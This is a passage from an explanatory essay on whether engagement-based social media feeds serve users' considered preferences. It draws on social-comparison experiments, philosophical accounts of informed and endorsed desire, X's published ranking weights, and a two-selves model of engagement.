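Facebook then had profiles and lists of friends but, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, no feed of posts and no general photo sharing. With no feed to rank, a ranking model cannot have caused the harm. Students had to open each other's profiles, much as Norwegians had to type in a neighbour's name to see his income. If comparison was the cause, people can make themselves miserable with it without a ranked feed, and adding one would at most worsen an existing problem.

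The college study provides no direct evidence about whether students endorsed their choice to join. They joined because they wanted to, and nobody asked them whether they would still have joined if they had known what it would do to their mood. An economist relying on revealed preference would say they gained something worth more to them than what they lost, but they may also have joined because everyone else had.

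### Paying to stay, and paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and two other economists designed an experiment to separate those two possibilities in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They distinguish what an app is worth to someone when everyone else has it from what the app's existence is worth to them. The distinction doesn't matter for most products, since a kettle is just as useful if nobody else owns one. But a student who doesn't use Instagram may be worse off on a campus where everyone else does than on a campus where no one does.

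The researchers recruited more than 1,000 American college students and asked those who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would accept to deactivate it for four weeks. They told students that a computer would pick a sum and that one student from each university might receive that offer, but only if the sum was higher than an amount she had stated. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than they wanted could not raise the offer and might lose them one they would have taken.

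Each student first considered leaving alone, then leaving when all the other participating students at her university had also been asked to leave in return for money. Finally, she chose between keeping things as they were and having every participating student's account deactivated, including her own. For that last choice, she could ask to be paid or offer to pay. The average answers from current users were as follows.

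| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while everyone else stays | Wants 55 dollars | Wants 47 dollars |
| Leave when the others have been asked to leave | Wants 39 dollars | Wants 37 dollars |
| Everyone leaves, including the user | Would pay 24 dollars | Would pay 6 dollars |

Students wanted to be paid to give up an app that, on average, they would have paid to get rid of. The economists describe this with a simple model. Let $X$ be the fraction of other people who use the app. A student's wellbeing is $u(1, X)$ if she uses it too and $u(0, X)$ if she doesn't, both measured in dollars, and it is zero if nobody uses it. Since the apps are free, she uses one whenever

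$$u(1, X) - u(0, X) > 0$$

She is in what the economists call a trap if that is true and, at the same time,

$$u(1, X) < 0$$

so that she would be better off if the app did not exist. Both can hold only if $u(0, X)$ is lower still, which means that being without the app among people who have it is worse than using it.

For TikTok, the average of $u(1, X)$ is −24 dollars and the average difference between using it and not using it is 55 dollars, so the average of $u(0, X)$ is −79 dollars. The average user is 24 dollars worse off using TikTok along with everyone else than she would be if it disappeared from campus, and she would be 79 dollars worse off if she were the only one without it. The same calculation for Instagram gives −6 and −53 dollars. These figures are rough because even the largest deactivation offered would have covered only participating students at one university.

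An average can hide a few extreme views, so the shares matter too. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid something to have everyone's account deactivated. The researchers also simply asked users whether they would rather live in a world without the app. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes. The share of users who would rather be without an app therefore depends a good deal on how researchers ask, and for TikTok it nearly halves when no money is involved.

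The students who took part were also not typical. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who started the survey were willing to join the deactivation study, and some of the others said they refused because they did not want to be without the app. Among Instagram users, 39 percent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who were willing to join. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent overall, which is still close to half. Nearly three-quarters of the users in the main sample were women, and all were college students, whose friends are likely to use the same app.

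Doubt that the researchers could really remove Instagram from a campus probably does not explain the result. Students put the chance at about 45 percent on average, but those who gave higher estimates valued the app's existence even less. A general dislike of phones or technology companies probably does not explain it either. Students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them whether or not others did, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them.

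It is harder to say how much of this has to do with comparison. When the researchers asked users who wished the app didn't exist why they still used it, 40 percent of those on TikTok and 76 percent of those on Instagram gave the fear of missing out as their main reason. That fear overlaps with status-checking, but it also includes practical concerns, such as knowing when a party starts. Status may also help explain why students still wanted to be paid to leave when the others had been asked to leave too, even though they would have paid for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues note that this fits research finding that people value having something that others are excluded from.

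The experiment shows that people can choose something with money at stake and also be willing to pay for it to disappear. This finding doesn't require assuming that anyone lacks self-control or misunderstands what the app does to them. A student may think it over carefully and conclude that she is right to be on Instagram while everyone else is, but that she would prefer a campus without it. Whether she endorses using the app therefore depends on what other people will be doing.

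The same can be true of a single post. The woman on the train may want to see her classmate's news if everyone else from their year will see it, because she doesn't want to be the only one who hasn't heard. She may still prefer that none of them posted about promotions. Hiding these posts only from her would leave her out of the conversation, but showing her more of them would give her more posts she wishes nobody had shared.

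## Which preferences should count when people envy or want to know their standing

The twenty seconds that the woman on the train spent on her classmate's post are good evidence of what she will do next time, so a company that only wants to predict her behaviour makes no mistake in using them. It may be mistaken if it also takes them to show what she wants or what would be good for her. Whether it is mistaken depends on which of her preferences count. These could be the ones she acts on, the ones she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly, or the ones she wants to be moved by.

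An example makes these answers easier to compare. Suppose Helen posts that she got a raise and now earns 62,000 pounds a year. Four colleagues each look at the post for twenty seconds and then open her profile.

- Owen admires her and wants to know how she did it.
- Ruth does the same job for 54,000 and had no idea that anyone earned more.
- Colin thinks Helen got the raise by flattering the boss. He broods about it until bedtime and hopes her next project fails.
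- Nadia is afraid of falling behind. She finds that she earns slightly more than Helen, which calms her until the next morning, when she looks up somebody else.

The app's records are the same for all four.

### Taking people at their choices

If people want whatever they choose, all four want more posts about pay. One advantage of this view is that nobody has to judge whether Colin's reasons are good enough. The view is also often right. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, and see no reason to doubt that she prefers chocolate.

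In other cases, choices vary with things that should not matter. Laibson (2010), who co-wrote that article, compared ways of offering the same pension plan at a typical American firm. About 40 percent of employees join if they have to sign up, 50 percent if signing up means ticking a box, 70 percent if they have to choose one way or the other, and 90 percent if the firm enrols them unless they object. Because enrolment depends on how the firm offers the plan, it can't settle how many employees really want a pension. Laibson calls the claim that people's choices show what they should do "a philosophical position".

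Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make a choice a less reliable guide to a person's real interests: she accepts a default, the options are complicated, she has little experience of the results, someone is marketing to her, and the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Several of these apply to feeds. For example, none of the four people went looking for Helen's post, although opening her profile was a more active choice.

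Experience helps only in part. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes them about a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. Colin gets similar feedback about his mood, because he feels bad the same evening. But he gets almost no feedback about how looking at a post affects tomorrow's feed, because he can't see why a post is there.

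Timing is the most serious problem. In a standard model of impatience, people count anything that comes later at only a fraction $\beta$ of its full value. Beshears and colleagues use it to explain why someone might plan to make a worthwhile investment and then never make it. The same model can describe a tempting look at a post. Suppose looking gives Colin a satisfaction of $r$ at once and costs him $c$ an hour later. With the post in front of him, he looks if

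$$r - \beta c > 0$$

That morning, both the satisfaction and the cost were still to come, so he counted both at the lower rate and would have approved of looking only if

$$\beta r - \beta c > 0$$

which means only if $r$ is greater than $c$. He therefore looks against his own earlier judgment whenever $\beta c < r < c$. If looking is worth 4 and costs 6, and $\beta$ is one half, the look is worth 1 to him in the evening (4 − 3) and −1 in the morning (2 − 3).

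This does not establish that the morning judgment is the right one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an app to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. They treat the preferences of the patient, forward-looking self as the person's actual ones, but acknowledge that the person could also be said to have two inconsistent sets. Their assumption is reasonable but needs a defence, and the usual one is that the patient self takes more into account.

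### What people would want if they knew more

The economist Harsanyi makes that defence explicit in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He contrasts the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He calls these informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea, considered preferences, to feeds in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, and add that the person should have a richer set of options. If Nadia had a reliable salary survey, for example, she might lose interest in her colleagues' profiles.

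Owen's wish to read about Helen probably survives this test. Ruth's case is puzzling because a Ruth who knew all the relevant facts would already know what Helen earns and have no reason to look. The philosopher Peter Railton's version avoids this problem because he considers what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The informed Ruth would surely want the real Ruth to find out.

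Harsanyi can reach the same result by describing the choice more exactly. The philosopher James Griffin had described someone who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi replied that this person's informed preference is for eating caviar *with* a trained palate, and that he has no such preference for eating it now. Ruth's informed preference is likewise for looking while she does not know. Once she knows, that preference is no reason to show her the next ten posts about pay.

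Philosophers who appeal to informed desire disagree about Colin's case. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the likely results of satisfying the desire and of not satisfying it. Colin would picture the evening of brooding, and then the evening he could have had instead. If he still felt the urge to look, Brandt would count the urge as rational.

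Harsanyi rejects this, using the case of a drug addict whose craving survives the procedure although he has concluded that he would be better off without the drug. He sees no reason for the addict to let a psychological procedure overrule his own judgment. Harsanyi gives weight to the conclusion a person reaches after careful thought, especially if the person acts on it, for example by seeking medical help. By that standard, Colin's urge to look counts if he has thought it over and decided to carry on, but not if he has decided he is better off not looking and has asked a friend to change his password.

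Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious, including compulsive ones. His example is a person who washes his hands astonishingly often for no obvious reason. Nadia's checking may also be compulsive, since the relief never lasts. But a few visits to other people's profiles aren't enough to show that, because many people like to be reassured now and then.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

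In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider explains the terms that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to describe how people regard their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as opening Helen's profile. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because the person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. An addict who craves a drug but hates being ruled by the craving has a second-order volition against it.

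In these terms, Nadia disowns her checking if she wishes the need for reassurance did not drive her. Colin might disown his resentment, or he might stand by it if he thinks the raise was unjust and he ought to be angry.

Frankfurt also describes "wantons", people who have no second-order volitions and don't care which of their desires they act on. Few people are like that about everything, but many may be like that about their feeds. If Colin has never wondered whether he wants envy to decide what he reads, he has neither endorsed nor disowned his looking, so neither a critic of feeds nor a company can claim that he agrees with them.

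The table shows what each answer implies about the four readers.

| Reader | Actual choice | Informed desire | Second-order endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, who admires Helen | Wants to look | Probably wants to look | Probably endorses his interest |
| Ruth, who learns she earns less | Wants to look | Wants to look, at least once | Probably endorses her interest |
| Colin, who broods | Wants to look | Depends on his considered judgment | Depends on whether he stands by his anger |
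| Nadia, who seeks reassurance | Wants to look | Does not count if she is acting on a compulsion | Disowns it if she wishes she could stop |

The three answers therefore agree about Owen and mostly about Ruth. For Colin and Nadia, actual choice can differ from both informed preference and second-order volition, which can also differ from each other. Suppose Colin is underpaid too. With full information he would want to see Helen's salary, because it would help him ask for more, yet he may be ashamed that envy made him look. His informed preference favours looking, but his second-order volition is against the desire that led him to it. Or suppose Helen invented the raise to sell a course on negotiating. Owen may be proud of his admiration, but if he knew the facts he might want nothing to do with her post.

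For a feed, informed desire is a more useful standard than second-order endorsement, because a company decides what people see but has little control over why they look. Second-order endorsement still matters as evidence, because someone who is ashamed of what drew him to a post may well not want the next one.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of envy

Harsanyi was mainly concerned with how a society should weigh its members' interests. He imagined someone choosing between two societies without knowing which position in them he would occupy, with an equal chance of each. Such a person would pick the society with the higher average utility, where utility measures how well a life satisfies the preferences of the person living it:

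$$W = \frac{1}{n}\left(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n\right)$$

Here $U_1$ to $U_n$ are the utilities of the $n$ people in the society, and $W$ is what Harsanyi calls social utility. He wanted $W$ to reflect people's true preferences but exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when these would survive full information and careful thought.

Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences because utilitarian duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. However much goodwill someone has towards Colin, it can't oblige them to help him hurt Helen. Colin remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences have no claim to be counted. Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view, and admits that he himself knows of no clear general criterion for separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones.

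This argument is about what other people owe Colin and does not settle what is good for him, so it does not justify a company in discounting every click that came from envy. In his later essay, Harsanyi separates these questions, judging a person's choices both by that person's own informed preferences and by the interests of others that morality protects. Colin's hope that Helen's project fails gets no weight in social utility, but his sleep does, and so does his interest in knowing whether his employer underpays him. The economist Ng, replying to Harsanyi, goes further in one respect, arguing that social evaluation should ignore any concern for others, kind or malicious, that makes no difference to how the person himself feels. Colin's miserable evening still counts on Ng's view, because it is something he feels.

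Harsanyi's reason also applies to fewer preferences than he lists. Showing Colin a post does not hurt Helen unless he uses it against her, and benign envy includes no wish to hurt anyone. If Owen's admiration turned into benign envy, goodwill towards him would be a reason to help him get his own raise.

### When a painful comparison is useful

Ruth's reason for looking is the strongest case for endorsing a comparison that hurts. Someone who finds out that she earns less than her peers may feel worse, but can then ask for more or look for another job. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) tested how such news affects people. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* put the salaries of California's state employees in a searchable database, which covered all University of California employees except students and casual workers. The researchers emailed a random selection of employees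 at three campuses to ask whether they knew about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees at those campuses.

About a fifth of employees responded, and the main analysis covers 6,411 of them. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to nearly 50 percent. The researchers asked what people had looked up at only one campus, where 87 percent of those who used the site because of the email had checked colleagues in their own department.

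Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their work and pay, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about 20 percent. The share who were both dissatisfied and very likely to look rose by 5.2 points, or about 40 percent. Employees above the median showed no significant change. The effects came mainly from the lowest-paid quarter, and rank in the department mattered more than the size of the gap in pay.

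These figures compare everyone who received the email, including people who ignored it, with everyone who did not. If the email worked only by sending people to the site, its effect on those it sent there was about 3.6 times as large. The researchers also sent some employees a similar email about a list of top administrators' salaries. That email had no significant effect on lower-paid staff, so reading the words "pay inequality" probably does not explain the results.

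Card and colleagues warn against concluding from satisfaction alone that the database harmed the lower-paid, because learning that coworkers earn more might improve a person's prospects while making her less satisfied for now. Harsanyi's account helps explain why she might still be glad to know. He argues that people want to actually have money, success and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of having them. If Ruth had been happy only because she thought 54,000 was the going rate, she might not want that happiness back.

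Nobody asked the employees whether they were glad to have looked. Two to three years later, people in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but that could be chance. The researchers generally found no significant effect on later salaries either, though California was in a severe recession, when raises and new jobs were hard to get. The experiment shows that comparing pay can make people want to look for a better job, but it doesn't show that this helped them get one.

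The case for letting people see pay is still strong, because secrecy benefits employers. Card and colleagues report that about a third of American companies had contracts forbidding staff to discuss their pay, and conclude that employers have an incentive to keep it secret. A feed that hid Helen's salary from Ruth to spare Ruth's feelings would help Ruth's employer keep underpaying her.

### Whether to believe what people say on reflection

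People's considered answers may flatter them. Colin would rather be someone who does not care what Helen earns, so he may say that he never wants to see such posts and mean it only while he is saying it. The same doubt applies to the Facebook users who told researchers they wished they had not seen a post. Beshears and colleagues agree that people sometimes give such answers to make an impression, but point out that people also behave in certain ways to make an impression. Someone may like a friend's promotion post only so that the friend will see the like. Beshears and colleagues conclude that economists should treat both what people say and what they do as evidence to explain.

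Stated preferences are more credible when people act on them. About 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the past year in a failed attempt. Those attempts suggest that many of them meant what they said. But at one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they saved too little for retirement, a third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. They may have been procrastinating, or they may have given the answer that sounded responsible. Harsanyi's theory allows for either, since he also classes as spurious the preferences that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. When people say they don't care what others earn, that could be one of these preferences.

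People may also deny envy that does influence them. Colin may insist that he is only keeping an eye on the market. His answer can still be useful, because he can say whether he wants more such posts without explaining why. But his motive is a relevant fact, so if he is wrong about it, his answer is not fully informed. A friend could point out that he never looks up the pay of people he likes, and let him draw the conclusion. Denying envy can hide regret about seeing such posts, but it can also lead someone to claim she is bored by posts she would be sorry to miss.

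Some people will still want to know their rank. A saleswoman may enjoy the monthly league table and want to see it even though she accepts that she feels awful in the months when she comes ninth. Harsanyi thought that people often take up status-seeking as a means to something else and then, against their own informed preferences, let it crowd out activities they would value more. That may be true of her, but a critic would have to show it. Harsanyi gives the example of Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject. Likewise, a critic may tell the saleswoman that she has misjudged how the table affects her, but not that rank is an unworthy thing to want.

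### The charge of paternalism

Even if people's reflective answers are reliable, it may be wrong to use them to override people's choices. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected that Harsanyi's wish to set aside rash or heated choices made his theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual liberty. Someone has to decide which states of mind disqualify a choice, and a company that earns money from people's attention is poorly suited to do so.

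Harsanyi's own reply is that, except in extreme cases, nobody may use force to keep an alcoholic from drinking, but nobody has to buy him another drink. Moving Helen's posts down Colin's feed is closer to declining to buy the drink, because he can still open her profile. The comparison is imperfect because an alcoholic knows when a friend has refused him, but Colin won't know that the app has moved a post unless it notifies him.

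Beshears and colleagues say they would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism without hesitation, but they think an institution can advise people as a doctor does, leaving them free to ignore the advice. They say a government should do this only when different measures of what people want mostly agree, and should otherwise withdraw. If Nadia says she wants to stop checking, has deleted the app twice and feels no better after years of using it, the measures agree, and the app could show her fewer posts that prompt comparison and let her reverse the change. If Colin disowns his habit of looking one day and defends it the next, the measures conflict, and by the same standard the app should leave his feed as it is.

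A government can withdraw and leave a saver alone, but it is less clear what withdrawing would mean for an app, which has to put something at the top of the screen. Ordering posts by clicks favours Colin's evening preferences over his morning ones, and showing the newest first favours whoever has just posted. The charge of paternalism is therefore a reason to let people see and change how the app orders their posts, but it is no reason to prefer ranking by clicks.

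Harsanyi argues that it is morally wrong to make a competent adult live by someone else's values, and that nobody has rational grounds for defining another person's interests by those values. This limits what critics of feeds may claim. A critic who finds Colin's brooding petty or Nadia's checking sad must still show that they would disown it themselves. For Colin, the critic must show that when he is calm and knows how his looking affects his evenings and his feed, he would rather the app did not treat it as a request for more. If he knows all that and still wants to see Helen's posts, the app's inference about what he wants is correct, even if everyone who knows him wishes he would stop.

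## Why clicks alone do not tell a ranking model envy from liking

A ranking model predicts what Colin will do with a post, but not whether he would stand by having looked at it.

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its feed, so outsiders can follow how it turns such predictions into a ranking. When someone opens the app, it collects candidates, the posts it could show, partly from accounts the person follows and partly from strangers. There are a few thousand of them, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through X's August 2026 code with the help of AI. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this person is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on, based on what the person did with earlier posts. As X (2026) explains in the notes to its code, the app then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

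$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and $w_i$ is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018) already described a feed that uses the same kind of sum and presented it as a reasonable way to balance several aims.

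### What X counts

X's list of actions includes likes, replies, reposts, profile visits and dwelling on a post. It also includes tapping "not interested" and muting, blocking or reporting, all of which have negative weights. In August, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and each second of predicted dwell time 0.004. The model also predicts whether the person will dwell on the post at all, but that prediction had a weight of zero, and a profile visit seems to have had zero as well. If the woman on the train had been using X, a prediction that she would look at her classmate's post for twenty seconds would have raised its score, but a prediction that she would open his profile apparently would not have.

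Here is how those weights would rank the promotion post against a post about pottery, with invented predictions for her.

| Predicted action | Weight | Promotion post | Pottery post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking, per second | 0.004 | 20 seconds, adds 0.080 | 10 seconds, adds 0.040 |
| Like | 0.5 | 5% chance, adds 0.025 | 12% chance, adds 0.060 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% chance, adds 0.050 | 0.5% chance, adds 0.025 |
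| Score | | 0.155 | 0.125 |

The promotion post comes first, although she is less than half as likely to like it. Its predicted twenty seconds add as much to its score as a 16 percent chance of a like would. This assumes that the predicted seconds enter the formula unchanged, but X's model may rescale them first.

Replies may raise a promotion post's score more than staring does. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. Former classmates often follow each other, and people feel they have to congratulate someone on a promotion. At the higher weight, a 1 percent chance that she writes "Congratulations!" adds 0.2, more than her looking and liking combined. She might write it because she is pleased for him, to be polite, or to hide that she isn't pleased. Researchers suspected this last motive behind some of the positive comments from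 envious users.

X then adjusts the scores. An author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent, and a later step penalises posts that are too similar. The first adjustment has no effect when five different classmates each announce a promotion. The second might reduce how many of those posts appear, but it would do the same to five pottery posts, because it depends on how similar the posts are, not on why people look at them.

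According to X's notes, the model that ranks its feed learns what is relevant to a user entirely from that user's engagement. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that outside researchers reviewed the August code before its release, though X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

Dwell time has also become more important on X. When the company, then called Twitter, published an earlier version of its code in 2023, the code appeared not to predict dwelling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this because optimising for such signals promotes posts that people can't help "rubbernecking" even if they would never share them. By August 2026, viewing time was in the formula. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus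 on Read Time* reported that Musk, who owns X, had described a new model to predict it more accurately. Musk also claimed that "user active seconds" were growing exponentially, but nobody has independently verified his figures, and X has not disclosed how much weight the new model will have in the ranking.

None of this shows how Instagram or TikTok weigh the same signals.

### When counting only endorsed looks changes the order

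Suppose an app that ranks posts by engagement has to choose between a comparison post about a former colleague's new house and a hobby post about bookbinding. The comparison post holds the attention of 40 percent of the people who see it, and the hobby post holds 25 percent. On reflection, people endorse 45 percent of their looks at the comparison post and 85 percent of their looks at the hobby post. These figures are invented, and for simplicity people regret every look they do not endorse.

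| | Comparison post | Hobby post |
|---|---|---|
| Looks per showing | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Endorsed looks per showing | 0.18 | 0.2125 |
| Regretted looks per showing | 0.22 | 0.0375 |

An app that ranks by attention puts the house first. One that counted only endorsed looks would put the bookbinding first.

More generally, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities that the two posts hold attention, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the shares of those looks that people endorse. The order reverses when

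$$a_1 > a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{e_2}{e_1} > \frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

So the post that gets fewer looks has to make up for it with a higher rate of endorsement. The house post gets 1.6 times as many looks as the bookbinding post, but people endorse their looks at the bookbinding post about 1.9 times as often, which is enough.

Counting only the looks people endorse sometimes fails to change the ranking. In the Facebook survey, 45 percent of people who remembered a painful comparison post wished they had not seen it, and 55 percent did not. If people endorsed 55 percent of their looks at the house, it would get 0.22 endorsed looks per showing and stay just ahead of the bookbinding. A more gripping post could stay ahead with even less endorsement. If people endorsed only 45 percent of their looks at a comparison post, it would still beat the bookbinding as long as it held the attention of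 more than 56 percent of viewers, even if nobody regretted looking at the bookbinding.

But counting only endorsed looks treats a regretted look as harmless, as though the person had scrolled past. If an endorsed look is worth 1 and a regretted look costs $c$, the value of showing a post is

$$V = a\,[\,e - c\,(1 - e)\,]$$

If a regretted look does half as much harm as an endorsed look does good, the house is worth 0.07 per showing and the bookbinding about 0.19. If the harm equals the good, the house falls to −0.04, and the app would do better to leave the space empty. Any post's value becomes negative once $c$ is greater than $e/(1-e)$, which is about 0.82 for the house. Beyond that point, a post does more harm when it holds more people's attention, and ranking by attention also places it higher.

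Even at the survey's more favourable figure of 55 percent endorsement, the house falls behind the bookbinding once a regretted look does about a twentieth as much harm as an endorsed look does good. A pang that is gone by the next post might do less harm than that, but an evening of brooding would do far more.

### Why more of the same data does not help

An app cannot do these calculations from its records, because the records do not include $e$. Suppose 1,000 people see the post about the house and 400 stop to look. Whether 180, 340 or all 400 of them would endorse having looked, the app records the same 400 looks.

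This is an identification problem, which means that no amount of data of a given kind can settle the question. If $s$ is the rate of endorsed looks and $r$ the rate of regretted ones, the app observes only their sum:

$$a = s + r$$

The estimate of $a$ has a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points after 1,000 showings and about 0.05 percentage points after a million. More showings can make the estimate of the sum very precise, but they don't reveal how the sum divides between envy and liking.

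Apps record more than looks, but the other records would help only if envy and liking left different traces. A long look without a like can have causes other than envy. The post may report a death in a friend's family, or the person may never press "like" on anything. A model could group looks with similar patterns, such as long silent looks late at night, but it couldn't tell which kinds of looking people would endorse unless somebody asked a few of them. Even then, envy and liking would have to produce different patterns, and they did not for the four people who read Helen's post.

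Lerman argues on similar grounds that finer tracking, longer histories and more accurate prediction will not close the gap between what people do and what they want. The arithmetic supports her when the extra data only records more of the same actions. But muting a friend or deleting an app is also behavior, and it provides information that the person's earlier clicks did not.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

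Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of an app whose users each have an impulsive self and a patient self, and they side with the patient one. The company in the model only wants to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from misreading what they want.

A user goes through posts one at a time, and four quantities determine how it turns out for her.

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of a post to her reflective self while that self is still interested.
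- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time a post takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each post, that her reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that a post makes her impulsive self go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating.

The impulsive self reacts first. If it wants another post, she gets one, and the reflective self can only close the app when the impulsive self has lost interest. Her session therefore has two stages. In the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, she gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each post. In the second, her reflective self has had enough but her impulsive self carries on for another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, and each of those costs her $W$. This gives the average length of a session, $T$, and its average value to her, $S$:

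$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In the model, she can estimate what a session is worth to her, so she does not open the app if $S$ would be negative.

Two feeds can produce the same sessions but differ greatly in value to a user. Suppose a post is worth 4 to her while she is interested, and her time is worth 1 elsewhere.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
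|---|---|---|
| Chance that her reflective self wants more ($q$) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that her impulsive self wants more ($p$) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Posts she wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Posts after she had seen enough | 1 | 4 |
| Average session | 6 posts | 6 posts |
| Value to her | 14 | 2 |

On feed B, she might read two posts of news she was glad to have, then four about other people's kitchens. In this model, swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, not just the average, so a company couldn't tell the feeds apart by session length even if it logged a billion sessions on each.

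In the same model, starting with feed B and varying only $p$ shows what happens if a company makes its posts harder to stop reading without making them any better.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Average session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 posts | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 posts | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 posts | 2 |
| 0.857 | 8 posts | 0 |

If $p$ rises any further, she stops opening the app. The company would see her sessions lengthen until she suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest at the setting where the app is worth nothing to her.

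More engagement can also be good for her. If nothing on the feed is moreish, and the company finds posts that are better or that interest her for longer, her sessions become both longer and more valuable. The two effects can also combine, since news of friends may be hard to stop reading partly because it is worth having. Suppose that on feed B each increase of 0.1 in $p$ comes with an increase of 0.2 in the value of a post. A session is then worth most to her at a moreishness of 0.5, where its value is 7, compared with 6 at zero. Above 0.5, her sessions keep getting longer but are worth less to her.

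Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best feed for the user, it is either more moreish than the best one or keeps her interested for longer with posts that are worth less. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If the woman on the train wants to know how her classmate got promoted, a feed could do the same to her by giving her the answer in pieces over a fortnight. They also show that engagement is a safe guide when nothing on the feed is very moreish and all the posts are worth about the same. A feed for a gardening club might meet both conditions.

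All this is theoretical, and none of it is specific to social comparison. Funny videos also keep people scrolling, while envy may lead someone to leave the feed to look at a profile. The model also assumes that posts do not change the people who see them, which is doubtful over repeated rounds of ranking.

Session length alone cannot show a company which kind of feed it has, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking a small number of users how worthwhile their session was and comparing the answers with how long the session lasted. Longer sessions would be worth more to the user on feed A, but on feed B each extra post beyond a certain length would make the session worth less.

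In 2024, the same three researchers and Jens Ludwig named the general difficulty the inversion problem. Lerman describes it as the need for an algorithm to infer people's mental states from behaviour that is an imperfect sign of them. Predicting behaviour means reasoning from a person's state of mind to what they will do, but serving the person requires the reverse inference, and several states of mind can lead to the same act. The two-selves model is a small instance, in which $p$ and $q$ are the state of mind and session length is the behaviour. The four researchers argue in their paper's title that algorithms should infer mental state "and not just predict behavior". For a feed, that would mean predicting whether someone would endorse a look as well as whether they will look.

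### Whether quick reactions are easier to predict

The argument so far implies that a ranking model cannot distinguish envy from liking, so it would favour envy only where envy holds more attention. Lerman goes further, arguing that systems that learn from behaviour systematically favour fast, emotional reactions over considered ones because the fast reactions are more frequent, more consistent from person to person and easier to predict. Among teenagers, she writes, these reactions often involve social comparison, envy and threats to status.

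Lerman bases her point about predictability on a 2017 study of Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people vote on answers to questions. By her summary, people with more information to deal with relied more on mental shortcuts, which made their behaviour more predictable. Feeds also give people a lot of information, but voting on an answer about programming is very different from staring at a classmate's news. Lerman reports no test of whether ranking models predict looking out of envy better than looking for other reasons.

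A predictable post doesn't necessarily rank higher, because the ranking score rewards a high probability of engagement, and a model can predict with high confidence that someone will ignore a post. But predictability could still help a post. Suppose that pottery posts and comparison posts each hold the attention of 30 percent of people on average. The model can't predict which users will look at a pottery post, so it assigns everyone a probability of 0.30. It can better predict who will look at each comparison post, so it assigns 0.55 to half the users and 0.05 to the other half.

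With one comparison post and one pottery post, each ranks first for half the users. But a feed chooses from thousands of candidates. If ten comparison posts each appeal to a different random half of the users, nearly every user has at least one that scores 0.55, which outranks every pottery post. The comparison posts win because the model can match each one to the users it will engage, even though they are no more engaging on average than the pottery posts.

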